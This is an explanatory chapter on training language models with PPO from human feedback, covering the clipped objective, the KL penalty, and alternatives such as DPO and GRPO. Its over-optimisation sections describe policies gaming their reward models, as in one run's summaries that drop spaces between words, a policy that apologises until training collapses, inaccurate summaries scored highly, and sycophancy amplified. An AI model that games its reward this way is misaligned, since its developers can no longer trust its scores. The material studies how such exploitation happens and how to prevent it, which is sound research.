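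Even a factor of 0.95 per token shrinks a surprise quickly over a long text. In a 53-token answer, a surprise at the end adds only about 7% of its size to the first token's advantage, and in an answer of several hundred tokens it adds almost nothing. The training signal for the opening words then depends on how well the value model predicted the final reward early in the answer.

Developers therefore start the value model as a copy of the reward model, which can already score a finished text and only has to learn to predict that score before the text is finished. Huang and colleagues write that this greatly improves the first updates to the policy. OpenAI's largest reward models were unstable, which also made them a poor starting point for value models. During PPO, the value model learns by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the actual returns.

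Before updating the policy, Huang and colleagues whitened the advantages by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. About half the tokens in a batch then have a negative advantage, even if every answer got a good score. Whitening also keeps the overall scale of the rewards from affecting the size of the update, though the balance between score and penalty still matters.

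### The clipped update

The simplest update, the policy gradient, changes the model's weights to raise each token's log-probability in proportion to its advantage. Writing and scoring answers is slow, so developers want to make several updates with each batch. But the advantages describe the policy that wrote the answers, so they become less reliable as the policy changes. Schulman and colleagues (2017) reported in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that repeating the policy gradient update on the same data often led to "destructively large policy updates".

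Their solution begins with the ratio of a token's probability now to its probability when the policy wrote the answer:

$$\rho_t(\phi) = \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. The ratio is 1 before the first update on a batch. If the token's probability then rises from 0.50 to 0.65, the ratio becomes 1.3. The old policy in this formula is replaced with every new batch, whereas the KL penalty always compares the current policy with the SFT model.

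PPO maximises the average over all tokens of

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\phi) = \hat{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big].$$

The clip function replaces any ratio above $1+\epsilon$ with $1+\epsilon$, and any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ with $1-\epsilon$. With the usual clip range of $\epsilon = 0.2$, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

For a token with a ratio of 1.3 and an advantage of +2, the unclipped term is 1.3 × 2 = 2.6 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. PPO uses the smaller term, 2.4, which stays the same if the ratio rises further, so the token no longer contributes to the policy update. If the advantage is −2, the terms are −2.6 and −2.4. The smaller term is now the unclipped one, −2.6, so PPO keeps pushing the token's probability down.

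| Ratio | Advantage +2 | Advantage −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.4, still pushes up | −1.6, no further push |
| 1.0 | 2.0, pushes up | −2.0, pushes down |
| 1.3 | 2.4, no further push | −2.6, still pushes down |

PPO stops pushing a token's probability in only two of the six cases, and in both the probability has already moved in the right direction by more than 20%. A token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 1.3 did worse than expected but has become more probable, so PPO still pushes it down. This can happen because all tokens share the same weights. If the word "however" helped one answer in the batch and hurt another, an update that favours it in the first may raise its probability in both. A symmetrical clip would leave the mistake in place, so PPO ignores a large change only when it would improve the objective. Schulman and colleagues describe the result as a pessimistic estimate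 of how good the new policy is.

An earlier algorithm, trust region policy optimisation, set a strict limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies at every update, which required complicated mathematics. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that PPO's clip approximates such a limit with less computation. The clip is looser, because it only stops a token's own gradient from pushing its probability further, and updates for other tokens can still push its probability ratio past 1.2. The clip also applies to each token separately, so if all 50 tokens of an answer became 1.2 times as probable after a single batch, the whole answer would become about 9,100 times as probable.

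The clip limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it moves over many batches. If a token's probability started at 0.01 and rose by 20% with every batch, it would pass 0.5 after 22 batches, and training runs have hundreds. Only the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards its starting point.

The evidence for a clip range of 0.2 comes from simulated robotics tasks. Schulman and colleagues trained networks with two layers of 64 units on seven tasks, three times each, and scaled the results so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. A range of 0.2 averaged 0.82, compared with 0.76 for 0.1 and 0.70 for 0.3. Replacing the clip with a penalty on the KL divergence from the previous policy gave 0.74 at best. With no limit, the average was −0.39, mainly because one task went very badly. InstructGPT and the open reproduction used the same range for models many orders of magnitude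 larger.

The clip may have very little effect in language models. If developers make only one update per batch, the ratio is still 1 at the time of the update, and PPO becomes an ordinary policy gradient. Lambert reports that this is common and that the KL penalty is then what mostly restrains the policy. Tülu 3 used four passes over each batch for its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, but only one for its 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable.

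### Settings of two runs

The open reproduction used settings similar to InstructGPT's. It is valuable because Huang and colleagues published the code, the trained models and the records of each run.

| Setting | Open reproduction | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 1,000,000 | about 256,000 |
| Different prompts | 116,722 | about 31,000 |
| Answers per batch | 512 | 512 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 1, in 8 parts |
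| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.55 or 3.74 × 10⁻⁶ tried for the largest policy |
| KL coefficient β | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Clip range | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Temperature | 0.7 | 1 |

Both runs used each prompt eight or nine times, and the policy generated a new answer each time. The reproduction updated the policy about 7,800 times and InstructGPT about 4,000. OpenAI trained on each batch only once, but it split the batch into eight parts and updated the policy after each. By the second part the weights had changed, so the ratios could differ from 1 and the clip could take effect.

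The learning rate sets the size of each update, and training can fail if it is too high. When Ouyang and colleagues tried a range of rates on their smaller policies, every run above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ without the pretraining term broke down. They also tested batch sizes from 64 to 1,024 on the smallest policy and got the best human ratings with 512. Huang and colleagues used one learning rate for all three stages and all model sizes instead of searching this way, and repeated each run with four random seeds.

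### Details that can ruin a run

Even with the correct formula, PPO can fail because of implementation details such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to keep it from memorising examples. With dropout on, the same model gives the same text different probabilities each time. The ratio is then no longer 1 before the first update, and the KL penalty includes noise unrelated to any change in the policy. Huang and colleagues switched dropout off in all three stages.

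In a lecture on implementing PPO, Lambert says the hardest bugs are silent mistakes in the code rather than errors in the math. Masking, which tells the program which tokens to ignore, is a typical source. If the program doesn't mask the padding after an answer, penalties on tokens the policy never wrote can be counted in the return. The program keeps running, but the policy learns from slightly wrong numbers.

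The way a program averages the loss over tokens can also affect answer length. Many programs average first within each answer and then across answers, so each token counts for a quarter of a four-token answer but only a seventh of a seven-token one. Lambert warns that this can bias training with respect to length. For example, a long bad answer is discouraged less per token than a short one. Averaging over all the tokens in the batch avoids this, but gives long answers more influence overall.

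Huang and colleagues tested an optional step, rescaling the rewards in each batch as well as the advantages. Although this step has no obvious connection with style, the policies trained with it wrote shorter summaries, and the judge, OpenAI's model GPT-3.5, preferred them less often. Among summaries of similar length, the difference in preference largely disappeared.

### The same post before and after

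Huang and colleagues published summaries of the same Reddit posts by their smallest, 1-billion-parameter models. In one post, a 22-year-old with a girlfriend of five years has developed feelings for a friend. The girlfriend forced a confession, and the couple are spending a week apart. The scores come from the largest reward model.

| Writer | Summary | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Repeats the post's title, then gives advice in circles: "you're not in a relationship with someone who is a good fit for you". Breaks off in mid-sentence. | −6.72 |
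| SFT model | One sentence: the writer has feelings for a friend and is "not sure how to get them out of my head". | −3.42 |
| PPO model | "Been with GF for 5 years, recently started to have feelings for another person." Adds that the writer loves her deeply, is going crazy and is "Completely lost". | 2.87 |
| The poster | A long relationship, love for someone else, a confession, and a wish that the feeling would go away. | −1.66 |

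Supervised fine-tuning had already turned the base model's rambling into a summary. PPO then made it fuller, with 31 words instead of 18. It added the five-year relationship, without which the problem makes little sense, and adopted the forum's clipped style. It also left out the confession, which the poster had included in a much shorter summary. Under the sigmoid formula, the reward model's scores imply that people would prefer the PPO summary to the poster's 99% of the time. That figure is hard to justify, since the reward model's accuracy on real comparisons was about 69%.

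A second post shows that the reward model can score an inaccurate summary about as high as an accurate one. The poster's mother turned up the television while exercising and woke the poster, who took revenge by playing "Gangnam Style" on repeat, loudly enough to shake the walls. The mother then shut off the internet. The PPO model's summary says the mother made the walls vibrate and leaves out the revenge. The reward model gave this summary 1.33 and the poster's accurate summary 1.34. The SFT model's summary, which was both inaccurate and repetitive, scored −3.99. PPO had made the text more fluent and specific, but the summary still blamed the wrong person. Two posts are too few to show how often this happens.

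Huang and colleagues also marked which tokens the base model would have chosen, given the text up to that point. Most tokens in the trained models' summaries were the base model's first choice, and those that differed were mostly at the beginning and end. They take this as a sign that the ability to summarise comes largely from pretraining. But the comparison understates the effect of the changes, because changing the opening also changes which tokens the base model would choose afterwards.

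GPT-3.5 judged the largest PPO policy's summaries better than the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. PPO summaries were longer than SFT summaries, but they still did better when Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length.

### Mixing in ordinary text

PPO made GPT-3 worse at some things it could do before. To counter this, OpenAI added the last term of the objective, $\gamma\,E[\log \pi_\phi(x)]$, which rewards the policy for predicting text from GPT-3's original training data. Ouyang and colleagues call the models trained with this term PPO-ptx, and usually mean these models when they write InstructGPT. The table shows the largest models' scores, out of 100, on four public tests with no examples in the prompt.

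| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD v2) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Choosing the right continuation (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The SFT model had lost little translation performance, so PPO appears to be responsible for most of the drop there. On DROP, the SFT model had already lost nearly as much as the PPO model, and the extra term recovered little. Some of the losses may be due to style, because SQuAD and DROP measure how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. A model that replies in a polite full sentence loses points even if it is right.

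The program calculates the PPO update and then the pretraining update, multiplies the pretraining update by 27.8, and applies their sum. InstructGPT trained on eight pretraining texts for every episode, about two million in all, which doubled the training time. With only four texts per episode, the policy often continued to get worse at predicting ordinary text. Early tests suggested that using 32 improved human ratings, but training took several times as long.

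A stronger KL penalty also holds the policy close to an earlier model, but it did not work as a substitute for the pretraining term. When Ouyang and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 2, a hundred times the normal value, for their smallest policy, the scores on SQuAD and DROP still did not recover, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty covers only the answers that the policy writes to customers' prompts, while the pretraining term protects how the model handles other kinds of text. Adding the pretraining term made little difference to which answers the labelers preferred.

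OpenAI also prepared the starting point for PPO with this problem in mind. The SFT model in the table was trained for 16 passes over the labelers' demonstrations. PPO started from a different SFT model, trained for only two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in. Comparing InstructGPT with the SFT model in the table therefore does not isolate the effect of PPO, because their supervised training also differed.

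### The curves an operator watches

A run can take days, and the person running it monitors a handful of graphs. Three of them track the objective: the reward model's average score, the KL divergence from the reference model, and the score minus the KL penalty. In a working run, all three rise. The KL divergence rises because the policy has to move away from the reference model to learn anything. Hugging Face advises keeping it positive and ideally not too large. True KL divergence cannot be negative, so a measured average that stays below zero suggests a bug, for example in the masking.

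Other graphs show whether single updates are too big. The average probability ratio should stay near 1. Hugging Face gives 2.0 and 0.1 as examples of values that mean the policy is changing too drastically between versions. When that happens, the clip fraction, the share of tokens whose ratio is outside the clip range, also rises. Lambert notes that this fraction does not show exactly how often clipping stops an update, because PPO still updates a token outside the range if its probability has moved in the wrong direction. If the fraction is always zero, clipping has no effect, as happens with one update per batch.

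The value model's error is also worth plotting, because poor predictions produce poor advantages. So are the average length of the answers and the share that never end. None of these graphs includes human judgement. In the open reproduction, the two worst runs reached a higher total reward than the others of their size, and only a separate comparison of the summaries revealed the problem.

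## How far to optimise, and how failure shows

An operator cannot tell from a rising reward when to stop a run. The KL coefficient β largely determines how far the policy moves from the starting model to get a higher score, and an exact formula gives the result for an idealised version of the training. The formula explains how a slight preference in the reward model can become a habit in nearly every answer. It does not show whether the answers improve, which researchers have studied by deliberately training policies too far.

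### The ideal result of KL-penalised training

Leave out the optional pretraining term, and suppose that training could set the probability of every possible answer freely. For each prompt $x$, the objective is then the average of $r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over the answers of the policy $\pi$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. To find the maximum, define the policy

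$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for $r$ and putting the result into the objective turns the objective into

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first part is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

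Ideal training therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. If one answer scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

### How a small bias becomes a large habit

Suppose that 30% of the reference model's answers contain a list, and that a list adds 0.5 points to an answer's reward but makes no other difference. The odds of a list start at 30 to 70, and training multiplies them by exp(0.5/β).

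| KL coefficient β | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers with a list |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 30% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 41% |
| 0.25 | 7.39 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 98.5% |

An answer that scores half a point higher than the plain answer would win only 62% of comparisons, but a policy trained at β = 0.1 would almost never write the plain one. The policy moves towards the higher score wherever there is one, so it does not reproduce the mix of preferences among the judges. The open reproduction and InstructGPT used even smaller coefficients, 0.05 and 0.02. At 0.05, a 54.4% preference for jargon, which implies a 0.18-point lead, would raise jargon from 10% of answers to about 80%.

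Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general rule. They wanted to explain why models agree with users' mistaken beliefs, but the rule holds for any trait $g$ that can be measured in an answer. Their β is the inverse of the KL coefficient, so in their formulas a larger β means stronger optimisation. With β as the KL coefficient, the rule is

$$E_{\pi^*}[g]-E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]=\frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}.$$

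The trait becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that the reference model's answers to the prompt with the trait tend to have a higher exponentiated reward than those without it. In the example with β = 1, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.136 and $Z$ is 1.19. Dividing the covariance by $Z$ gives the rise of 11 percentage points.

Under weak optimisation, whether a trait becomes more or less common depends only on whether answers with it have a higher average reward than answers without it. Under strong optimisation, a few answers with very high scores can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose that answers without a trait all score 0, while 99% of those with it score −0.5 and the other 1% score 3. The trait lowers the average reward, and at β = 1 its share of answers falls from 30% to 26%. At β = 0.5, where optimisation is stronger, its share rises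 from 30% to 65% because most of the probability has moved to the few high-scoring answers, an increase that an audit comparing only average scores would miss.

A trait absent from the reference model's answers stays absent, since multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. A trait already in every answer can't spread further. Traits that appear in only some answers can change the most.

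### Where real training departs from the formula

PPO only approximates this result. Shapira and colleagues note that the approximation should be close if training runs nearly to convergence and the network is flexible enough to represent the ideal policy. Many runs stop earlier, so their habits are weaker than the formula predicts.

Chance also matters, because PPO learns only from answers the policy happens to write. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so few traits are completely absent. In the ideal picture, a trait that appears in one answer in a million and adds half a point of reward would reach about 2% of answers at β = 0.05 and nearly all of them at β = 0.02. But InstructGPT's 256,000 training episodes would probably not have included a single example. If one did appear and scored well, PPO would make the trait more common, and later batches would contain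 more examples to learn from.

The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real policy uses the same weights for all of them. An update that makes lists more likely in answers about cooking may also produce them in answers about grief, even if the reference model never wrote them there and the reward model does not score them higher.

Some developers replace the reference model with the current policy partway through a run. In theory, two such stages at the same β are equivalent to one stage at half the β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) found that in practice these resets also led to policies whose reward changed little when the policy itself changed slightly, and that the reward model scored the answers of such policies more accurately.

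Despite these differences, real PPO runs do amplify small biases. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained a chat model on a public set of human preferences in which about 8% of the answers were lists. The share was roughly the same among preferred and rejected answers. After PPO, about half of the model's answers were lists in most of the runs. By the formula, a rise from 8% to 50% at β = 0.05 needs a lead of only 0.12 points, equivalent to winning 53% of comparisons. A preference that slight is easy to overlook in the data. (Eisenstein and colleagues varied the coefficient, so the calculation is only an illustration.)

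### Measuring over-optimisation

The formula describes how highly the reward model scores the policy's answers, but that score only estimates human judgement. Over-optimisation begins when the score keeps rising but people no longer find the answers better. Finding that point with human judges would take a huge number of comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a model. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and called it the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised a policy against each proxy, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

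They did this with PPO, mostly with no KL penalty, and with best-of-n, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. In both cases the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

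$a$ and $b$ come from fitting the curves separately for each method. Roughly, $a$ describes the early gain and $b$ how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. The PPO curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, so a small improvement in the reward model can move the peak a long way. With invented values of $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 20. With $b=0.3$, it comes at 106, and the gain there is 1.7 times as large. The formula also implies that the whole gain is gone when $d$ reaches 2.7 times its value at the peak. It does not hold for the first small steps, where it would make the gain infinitely steep.

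Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

With larger proxies, the policy could be optimised further before the gold score fell. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were hardly better than chance. Using four times as much data improved results, but making four passes over the same data was no better than making one. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

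Gao and colleagues distinguish two ways the proxy goes wrong. Its scores contain random errors, so choosing high-scoring answers partly means choosing answers with lucky errors. If the errors vary as much as true quality, only half of the apparent gain is real. Such errors alone would slow the improvement but never reverse it. The reversal probably comes from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

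A simulation of this kind, like a test on held-out labelers, cannot reveal faults that all the judges share, such as overrating confident answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out this gap between what labelers choose and what people want.

### Two failed runs and later evidence

Over-optimisation occurred by accident in the open reproduction. In its two worst runs, both with 1-billion-parameter models, the KL divergence reached about 50 and 85. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so at 85 the policy gave its tokens, on average, about five times the probability that the SFT model did. At β = 0.05 the KL penalties were about 2.5 and 4.25 points, but the reward score rose by more than that in both runs. GPT-3.5, as the judge, chose the summaries from these runs over the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

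Huang and colleagues read the summaries and found that the policy had stopped putting spaces between words. One summary began "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". The content was sensible enough, and the reward model had probably seen no comparisons that taught it to penalise such text. The 1-billion-parameter reward models were also weak from the start, agreeing with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, which is worse than chance. The larger ones agreed with it on 73% and 77%.

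Failures are often easy to see in the model's writing. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly. The policy apologised more and more until training collapsed. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied about twice as much from the source. When the reward was for factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, since a vague summary has fewer details to get wrong.

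Over-optimisation also occurs in methods other than PPO. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same rise and fall in methods that have no separate reward model (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the pattern remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

A more accurate judge does not necessarily prevent over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges and a method other than PPO. A larger model, trained on Reddit votes, rated the results on a scale like the one used for chess players. With one judge that reasoned in writing before choosing, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. At that same point, the policy trained with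 the same judge model, but without any special training of the judge, was rated 542. Judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed test at every size, yet judges that answered immediately produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. The team also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

### Deciding when to stop

The safest stopping rule is to save the policy at intervals, have people or an automated judge compare the saved versions, and keep the best. An automated judge must be independent of the reward model's training data. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with both a large reward model trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones and a general language model not trained on them. The general model detected more over-optimisation.

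Disagreement among reward models can also warn of over-optimisation. The same team had trained many reward models on identical data with different random seeds. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary test answers, but their rankings of the policy's answers differed more and more as PPO continued. An operator can track this disagreement without new human judgements.

Another approach is to limit the KL divergence in advance, with a fixed budget or a larger β. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty gave a higher proxy score at a given divergence but no better gold score, so it was equivalent to stopping early as far as the gold score was concerned. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with open models and made a quarter of the preference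 labels wrong to imitate disagreement among people. With a single reward model, they needed a β of 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation under PPO, and the final policy was considerably worse than the best they achieved by other means.

How large the budget should be depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit for a simplified setting with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$. The achievable gain grows roughly as

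$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}.$$

A budget much below log M wastes some of the data, and one much above it risks over-optimisation. The budget should therefore grow very slowly, because going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only doubles log M and raises its square root by 40%. The team tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. The formula fitted well, though a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest proxies.

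These tests used best-of-n and a direct reweighting of sampled answers, so the same numerical budget does not apply to PPO. Best-of-n with 1,000 answers has a KL divergence of about 5.9, but PPO moves much further from the starting policy for the same improvement, so a developer using PPO has to find the budget by experiment.

A KL limit also does not correct the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a last resort that restricts the damage a faulty reward can do. Because the penalty slows training, some developers now omit it when a program can check the answers. Ackermann and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the policy's gradient, which steers training away from narrow peaks in the reward. They argue that these peaks are often errors in the reward model. In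 their tests with learned rewards, a GPT judge preferred the resulting answers to those from training with a KL penalty. The method does not guarantee protection against broad errors, such as a consistent preference for long answers.

### Fresh comparisons

Developers can also collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. The reward model then learns from the kind of text the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues calculated from their PPO formula that splitting a run into $k$ rounds should add $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold score. Going from one round to two would add 0.69$bd$, but going from three to four would add only 0.29$bd$.

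*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the approach with four rounds of PPO on a small model, again with a larger reward model in place of people. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences with every method of combining the data. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, and most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

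Restarting each round from the SFT model was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, it did not recover from earlier over-optimisation, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. By then the policy's answers had become too uniform for PPO to find better ones. An operator who discovers over-optimisation late may therefore have to return to an earlier version of the policy as well as correct the reward model.

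### Several reward models

It is harder for a policy to exploit several reward models at once if they make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then tried scoring answers by the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose an answer gets about 2 points from four models and −1 from the fifth. The average is still 1.4, but the lowest score is −1, so training on the lowest score discourages that answer.

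With best-of-n, using the lowest score or the disagreement penalty prevented over-optimisation, even when the team drew 12,500 answers per prompt. With PPO, both methods reduced it, and adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model had needed a coefficient twenty times as large.

Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with human preferences. They compared groups of five reward models that shared a base model with groups whose base models were each pretrained separately. The separately pretrained groups did better. With best-of-n, the summaries they chose beat the SFT model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for groups that shared a base model and 85.3% for single reward models. But lists, length and copying still increased with the separately pretrained groups, because all five members rewarded them.

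The two studies probably differ because their preferences came from different sources. Coste and colleagues treated the gold model's judgements as correct and added random errors, which tend to affect each reward model differently. Human comparisons also contain preferences that every reward model trained on them will learn, and averaging the models' scores does not remove those.

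## PPO or another method: the choice and what deployed models used

PPO needs a lot of memory and has many settings that developers can get wrong, so they have looked for simpler ways to use the same human comparisons. Some drop the reward model, others drop the value model, and the simplest doesn't train the policy at all. Comparing these methods with PPO also helps separate the effects of PPO from the effects of the preferences it optimises.

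### What each alternative leaves out

Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged and picks the highest-scoring of n answers. The model must generate n answers for every request, so the method suits testing a reward model better than serving millions of users. Rejection sampling does the selection during training instead. The developer draws several answers to each training prompt, keeps the best and fine-tunes the policy on it as if a person had written it. This needs little more than the code for supervised fine-tuning, but the policy learns nothing from the rejected answers. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) found that random errors in the reward hurt a method of this kind more than one that learned from every answer, because a single mistakenly high score can decide which answer the policy imitates.

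Direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in May 2023, removes both the reward model and the writing of new answers. It starts from the formula for the ideal result of KL-penalised training. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

A reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels, and what remains is a loss for the policy itself:

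$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

If β is 0.1 and DPO training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 4 and lowered that of the rejected one by 6, the implied gap in reward is 0.1 × 10 = 1. The loss is 0.31, the same as for a reward model that scores the two answers one point apart. DPO training is therefore ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed set of comparisons. According to *RLHF Book*, DPO produced no clearly influential models until late 2023, when developers found that it needed a lower learning rate.

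REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, uses the reward model and fresh answers as PPO does, but has no value model or clip. It treats a whole answer as one action and changes the answer's probability according to how far its reward is above or below a baseline, such as the average reward so far. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) writes several answers to each prompt and uses the average reward of the others as each answer's baseline. If four answers score 3, 2, 2 and 1, the best has an advantage (reward minus baseline) of 3 − 5/3 ≈ 1.33, the worst has about −1.33 and the other two have 0.

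Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, subtracts the average score of the whole group instead. The advantages become 1, 0, 0 and −1, three-quarters of the RLOO values. Many versions also divide by the spread of the group's scores. GRPO keeps PPO's probability ratio and clip, but gives every token in an answer the same advantage. It can do without an estimated reward model only when a program can check the answers, although *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as not needing one. For essays or advice, GRPO needs a reward model as much as PPO does.

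| Method | Models needed | New answers during training |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Policy, reward | No training |
| Rejection sampling | Policy, reward | Several per prompt |
| DPO | Policy, reference | None |
| RLOO, GRPO | Policy, reference, reward | Several per prompt |
| PPO | Policy, reference, reward, value | Usually one per prompt |

If every model has 7 billion parameters, PPO has to keep 28 billion in memory, RLOO and GRPO 21 billion, and DPO 14 billion. PPO also trains two of its models at once, and training a model takes several times as much memory as running it. DPO therefore suits a team with little hardware and a good set of comparisons. RLOO and GRPO suit a team that can generate many answers without much compute.

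All these methods can learn from the same labelled comparisons, but those that score new answers can also use prompts without labels. For example, in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), PPO raised a model's accuracy on a school mathematics test from 46% to 62%, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the test's training set. Adding mathematics and programming prompts to a general mixture did not improve the overall results.

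### Where DPO and PPO part

DPO and PPO would have the same ideal policy if the comparisons covered every possible answer and followed Bradley and Terry's model exactly, but real comparisons cover very few answers. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 50% each and never gives the third. The data contains a single comparison, in which the first answer beat the second. Any policy that sometimes gives the first answer and never gives the second then minimizes DPO's loss, even if it gives the third answer 90% of the time. PPO cannot end up with a policy that gives the third answer, because the KL penalty applies to whatever the policy writes.

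A real language model never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, but something similar happened in the open reproduction of OpenAI's summarisation work. Huang and colleagues trained DPO models alongside their PPO models and tracked the DPO models' implied rewards. These generally fell for both the chosen and the rejected summaries, which means the DPO models were becoming less likely than the SFT model to write either one. Some of the probability must therefore have moved to text that nobody had compared.

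The team also tested how well DPO's implied reward predicted people's choices on held-out comparisons. They trained DPO on the same comparisons, in the same order, as the ordinary reward models. DPO's implied reward was less accurate at all three model sizes, with four random seeds each. They suggest one reason is that DPO's task is harder. A reward model can score two summaries one point apart by changing one output number. To do the same at their β of 0.05, a DPO policy has to make one summary about 500 million times more probable relative to the other, which means changing the probabilities of many tokens.

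The smallest DPO model's summary of the Reddit post about a confession to a girlfriend scored 1.35, above the SFT model's but below the PPO model's. It consisted mostly of lightly edited sentences from the post, but it included the confession, which the PPO model had left out.

### Comparisons from 2024

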